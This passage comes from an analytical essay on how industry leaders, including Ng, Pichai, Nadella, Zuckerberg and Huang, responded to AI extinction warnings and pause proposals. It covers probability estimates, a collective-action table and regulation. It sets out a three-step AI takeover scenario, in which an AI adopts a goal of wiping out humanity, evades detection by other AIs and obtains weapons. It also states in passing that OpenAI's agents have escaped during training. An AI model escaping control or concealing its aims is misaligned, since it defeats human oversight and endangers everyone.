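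The newsletter also noted that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill. Ng could answer that established companies want only the rules they write themselves. That may be true, but then both supporting and opposing regulation count as evidence of capture, and it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Altman's record also fits the theory poorly. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he played the danger down as the company grew.

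Having a motive to make a claim does not settle whether it is true, and critics of the two documents have commercial interests too. Ng's businesses teach AI and build products with it, so they gain when models are cheap, open and improving. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and that leaders who warned of one must have ulterior reasons (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

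Ng repeated his accusation that month on Bloomberg TV. He called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, disagreed that the new wave was a campaign. It began with Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which reached 150 million views, and within days tech workers were writing joke versions of it. The Next Web, where Constantin writes, had looked into the wave and found that people were imitating each other rather than coordinating. That counts against a planned campaign, though companies can still take advantage of the panic even if they did not start it.

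Coxon does not fit Ng's theory well. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar pointed out in an interview on the public television station TPT that Coxon had left the company and so did not necessarily have anything to gain. Coxon was also not an isolated case, as more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had called in July for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

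Ng's concern is more relevant to Amodei's 2026 slowdown proposal, because companies that agree to limit their own progress could choose the limits that hurt newcomers most. This is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

### One in ten million

Ng also gave the Senate forum a number. He broke an AI takeover into three steps and estimated the chance of each over the next 100 years:

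1. A leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1 percent.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 percent.
3. It gains the means to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1 percent.

Multiplying the three gives the overall risk, and multiplying that by a population of eight billion gives the expected number of deaths:

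0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

8,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 800 deaths

Eight hundred expected deaths in a century is eight a year, which would make extinction by AI a very minor problem. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is at least a million times Ng's, and it covers only a decade. If Ng's risk were spread evenly over the century, Hubinger's estimate would be at least ten million times Ng's for the same decade. Hubinger is not an outlier among specialists. Fortune reported that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

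Ng offered a sentence or two of reasoning for each step but no data. For the first, he wrote that advanced AI was already smart enough to know that people want it to obey the law and avoid harm. But a system can know what people want and do something else. For the second, he cited society's growing ability to spot AI risks, and for the third, the safeguards around nuclear weapons. These are reasons to think each step unlikely, but they do not explain why the chance should be one in a hundred rather than one in ten.

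Errors in Ng's three figures multiply. If each is ten times too low, the risk becomes 1 in 10,000 and the expected deaths rise to 800,000. The steps are also connected, because an AI system able to hide its aims from every other system would probably be unusually capable, and so more likely to succeed at the third step. Each figure should therefore assume that the earlier steps have already happened, but Ng did not say whether his do.

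An estimate this small also requires Ng to be almost certain that his reasoning is right. If he were 99 percent sure of it and saw a 1 percent chance that the survey's answer of 5 percent was right instead, the risk would be at least 1 in 2,000, or 5,000 times his estimate.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said some of its assumptions were debatable, though he still believed the risk was "vanishingly small". He wanted Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop realistic scenarios and estimate the probability of each step. This work would be useful whoever is right, since Hubinger's 10 percent is also a personal estimate.

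## Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella: chief executives who did not sign

Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella did not attack the pause letter in public as LeCun and Ng did, although a pause would have affected their companies more directly. Google was building its own large language models, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was adding OpenAI's models to its search engine and office software. In interviews that spring, both men discussed slowing AI down but gave reasons for carrying on. Pichai doubted that companies could pause without governments, while Nadella thought stopping was the wrong approach altogether.

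### Pichai and the spirit of the letter

On 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter became news, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton interviewed Pichai on Hard Fork, their New York Times podcast. Pichai thought the people behind the letter meant it as a conversation starter and that "the spirit of it is good", as Mollman reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (2023). He recalled that Elon Musk had been deeply concerned about AI safety eight years earlier, and said he would never dismiss such concerns. He also called the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA a good model for AI, whereas Ng thought AI lacked the dangers that had justified the Asilomar rules.

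But Pichai would not commit Google to a pause, and said it was not clear to him how anyone would do it. Roose suggested he could simply email his engineers and tell them to take a six-month break. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Pichai replied. He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

Roose also asked Pichai how likely a more advanced AI was to destroy humanity. Pichai said there was "a spectrum of possibilities" and that this was one of them, but he gave no figure. He was just as unsure about the pace of progress, saying that the technology might stall after two more generations of models, though he did not expect that, or might advance a great deal within two years.

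### Why one company would not stop alone

Pichai was describing a collective action problem. The table below uses invented numbers to show how two rival companies fare when each can either pause or keep training. Company A's result comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| | Company B pauses | Company B keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| Company A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company A keeps training | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

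If Company B pauses, Company A gets 3 by pausing too, but 4 by training, because it pulls ahead. If Company B trains, Company A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by training. Whatever Company B does, Company A does better by training, and the same is true of Company B. So both train and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. This can happen even if both companies fully understand the danger. An email to Google's engineers would have changed only Google's choice.

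A government can change the payoffs by fining any company that keeps training. With a 2-point fine, training brings 2 points instead of 4 if the rival pauses, and minus 1 instead of 1 if the rival trains. Pausing is then the better choice in both cases, as long as the government can find out who is training.

The Future of Life Institute hoped that a public commitment by every laboratory might be enough. That could work if the companies fear the technology more than the table's payoffs reflect. If each 4 in the table were a 2, a company racing alone would do worse than if both paused. Each company would then prefer to pause if it were confident that the other would, and reliable monitoring could give it that confidence without any fine.

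The rivalry between Google and Microsoft looked more like the first version. Podcast Reports' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks A.I. on Freakonomics* (2023) quotes Nadella as saying that Google dominated search "by a country mile", but that Microsoft finally had a way to compete and would "push it super-hard". He was talking about search engines rather than the training of larger models. Still, the new models had given Microsoft its opening, and he clearly saw a reward for getting ahead.

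### Pichai's objection and the letter's own answer

Pichai was right about the problem, but it is a poor reason to reject the pause letter, because the signatories had seen it too. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not quickly arrange a pause themselves. Pichai could have supported that part. He told Hard Fork that AI was "too important an area not to regulate" and too important not to regulate well, but he did not call for a moratorium and said the idea needed a lot more thought. This left him closer to the signatories than Ng, who thought a government-imposed pause would be even worse than a voluntary one.

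It was reasonable to doubt that a pause was practical, because legislatures seldom pass a law within six months and an American law would not bind Chinese companies. But in the spring of 2023, the laboratories closest to training something beyond GPT-4 were nearly all in the United States and Britain, so those two governments could have covered most of them with a moratorium. A pause could also have hurt Google, which announced in May that it was training Gemini, a family of models meant to compete with GPT-4.

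The companies' lobbying also makes their appeals to government less convincing. Semuels (2023), in *Microsoft's CEO Responds to Concerns About AI*, reported that Google and Microsoft had both lobbied to keep general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, out of the European Union's AI Act. A company can want regulation and still object to a particular law, but if Google could not pause without governments, what it asked them to do mattered a good deal. The EU still included duties for general-purpose models in the final law.

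### Pichai on extinction risk since 2023

In June 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman put the chance of AI destroying human civilisation at about 10 percent and asked Pichai for his own estimate. Pichai again gave no number, but he went further than in 2023. "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high," he said, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He was still optimistic because he trusted humanity to deal with it.

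He reasoned that people can achieve almost anything if they all work towards the same goal. Uniting all of humanity this way is hard, but a high risk of catastrophe would give everyone the same interest in preventing it. People would therefore act to reduce the danger, an effect he called "self-modulating".

Governments have acted together against a global threat before. They agreed in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons after scientists found that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty worked. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, and the damage built up slowly enough for people to measure it. Climate change is a less encouraging example. Pichai compared AI to it on Hard Fork because both affect everyone, yet decades of warnings about the climate have not stopped countries from burning fossil fuels.

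Pichai's optimism also conflicts with his own point about the pause. Companies in a collective action problem can know about the danger and still keep going, because each loses by stopping alone. Shared fear helps only if it leads to an enforceable agreement. People would also have to recognise the danger in time, and in 2026 the industry was still far from agreeing on it.

Pichai returned to Hard Fork in May 2026. The hosts asked him about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human help. He said that Google had not reached that point, and that a responsible lab approaching it would consult far beyond its own staff. He added, "We all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI," according to a transcript of Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026).

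He did not explain how the companies would stop racing. In the same interview, he said that Google was "a bit behind" its rivals in long, complicated coding tasks and was working hard to catch up. Better coding would also help AI improve itself. The closer a company gets to AI that can do this, the more it may gain by beating its rivals to it, so an agreement would probably be easier to reach before companies get close.

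Pichai was more specific about government. The White House was preparing an executive order on AI, and the hosts asked whether officials should see models before their release. Pichai had not seen the final details but thought the approach "prudent", especially for cybersecurity, where an AI might find a flaw that affects a government agency. He did not want it to slow things down too much, though he said the balance might shift as AI became more advanced. In 2023, he also wanted governments involved but did not ask them to stop anything.

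He also rejected some "dire scenarios" in that interview, but he was talking about jobs, not extinction. When later asked why he used the term AGI less than Demis Hassabis did, he said that as the head of a very large company, "the language I choose to use might be different than other people". That answer is a reason to be careful with everything he says on the subject. He expected AGI within ten years and perhaps within three to five.

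### Google and the 2026 slowdown proposal

Hassabis gave Google's best-known response to the 2026 slowdown proposal, supporting it but saying the details needed work. Earlier that year he had proposed a new standards body to test the most advanced models for risks to national security. Huamani reports that he modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. The AI industry would probably fund it so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power.

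Pichai does not appear to have taken a public position on the slowdown proposal. His remark about avoiding a race is compatible with the proposal, but he made it more than three months before Dario Amodei published his essay. Hassabis's support is also weak evidence of what Pichai thinks, since Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement and Pichai did not.

### Nadella and the case against stopping

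Nadella had acknowledged the danger before either document existed. In February 2023, around the launch of Microsoft's AI-powered Bing, he told CBS Mornings that "Runaway A.I., if it happens, is a real problem" (Fortune, 2023). "Runaway AI" usually means a system that becomes more intelligent than its makers and escapes their control.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's first prominent response to the pause letter. "I don't see people pausing the research," he said at a conference in Washington on 12 April, according to *Microsoft president* (Capelouto, 2023). He thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing if regulation paused as well, and he wanted governments to move faster instead.

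Smith was right that nobody would pause. But he helped lead one of the companies involved, so he was partly predicting his own conduct. In his other argument, he overlooked that the signatories wanted lawmakers to speed up their work during the pause.

Nadella told TIME on 8 May 2023 that technology which helps people gain knowledge and do science had been central to the Enlightenment, so saying "now is the time to stop" did not seem "the right approach". He thought calls to stop working on AI were in some ways calls to give up economic growth. American productivity had grown by an average of 2.8 percent a year between 1948 and 1970 but by only 1.4 percent a year over the 15 years before the interview, and he hoped AI would bring back the faster rate.

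Those figures allow a rough estimate of what a pause could have cost. Suppose AI could restore the old rate immediately, and a six-month pause delayed the whole of that gain:

(2.8 − 1.4) ÷ 2 = 0.7

US output would then have been about 0.7 percent lower than without the pause, which is a lot of money. But the actual loss would almost certainly have been much smaller, because existing models would have stayed in use. Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for its office software, was available to only 20 business customers at the time, and Microsoft could have spent the six months bringing it to more.

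Nadella also told TIME that the whole industry should be judged by whether the benefits of AI "far outweigh" its consequences for society. This test makes sense for lost jobs or biased software, which he discussed at length, because people can measure and correct those harms. It works badly for extinction, since nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Nadella did treat control as a separate question, saying that people needed to discuss not only the present effects of AI but also how to keep any intelligent system under control and in line with human values. He thought regulators and governments should make the final decisions on both.

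### The missing signatures on the extinction statement

The extinction statement appeared three weeks after the TIME interview. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed it, but Nadella did not. The statement did not call for a stop to AI development, so his argument against stopping gave him no reason not to sign. His remark about runaway AI would even have been a reason to sign.

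Neither Nadella nor Pichai appears to have publicly explained why he did not sign. Nadella's willingness to discuss the "doomsday scenario" on Freakonomics Radio in June 2023 does not explain his decision. Pichai's view that the risk is "pretty high" fits the extinction statement well, but he said so two years after the statement came out.

### Nadella in 2026

In September 2026, Nadella responded to the slowdown proposal on social media within about a day. He wrote that AI was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. He welcomed the "deliberate pacing" needed to get alignment right and liked the idea of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. ANI's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) described his comments on evaluators as support for that part of Amodei's plan.

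Nadella disagreed about who should be in charge. He did not want "a handful of entities" to control the effort, and asked that academia and many countries and companies have a role. Wider representation would offer some protection against regulatory capture, but it also suits Microsoft. Nadella called at the same time for businesses to have greater control over the AI models they use, according to *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026), and Microsoft sells them the tools to do that.

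Nadella went into more detail in a memo to Microsoft's staff on the evening of 14 September. He wrote that as the risks rise, companies should take as much time as they need to make the technology safe, or they will lose their licence to operate (the public's permission to carry on). He compared this to the research and testing companies do before releasing a product, and wanted more outside testers. IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告：AI必须处于人类控制之下* (2026) also describes a 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models that Microsoft published that day. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that the dangers they had long worried about in theory had become very real.

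In October Nadella called for an "emergency brake" that would let people stop an advanced AI system while it was working, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026).

In 2023 he already wanted people to stay in control and thought that society would judge AI by its benefits. But he treated a call to stop as a threat to growth then, whereas in 2026 he accepted that safety could require companies to take longer. The Hugging Face break-in and the public argument that followed probably contributed to this change.

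The change is smaller than it may look. Nadella did not call for a halt, and "as much time as they need" lets each company decide how long that is. He did not say what level of risk should slow development or who could overrule a company that wanted to go ahead. His comparison with testing before release also does not address dangers during training, when OpenAI's agents have escaped. The signatories of the pause letter wanted to stop training itself, which Nadella has not endorsed.

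### Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed neither document, and in September 2026 both opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory already had the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and that companies faced "significant liability" if they caused harm. But a company would be liable for only part of the damage from a disaster, and no court could hold it liable after human extinction. Huang said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". He told CBS News on 18 September that there was no chance of the world ending in 2030 and no need to frighten people, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026). He did not deny that AI could do harm, but he thought existing laws on defective products and unauthorised access to computers could deal with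 it. He suspected that the companies asking for a slowdown wanted exemptions from such laws. His suspicion has some basis, since Amodei did ask for government help where the law prevents companies from cooperating, but OpenAI was also calling for mandatory national safety requirements, which would add to the law. Huang's claim about 2030 also does little to rebut Hubinger's estimate, which covered the decade to 2036.
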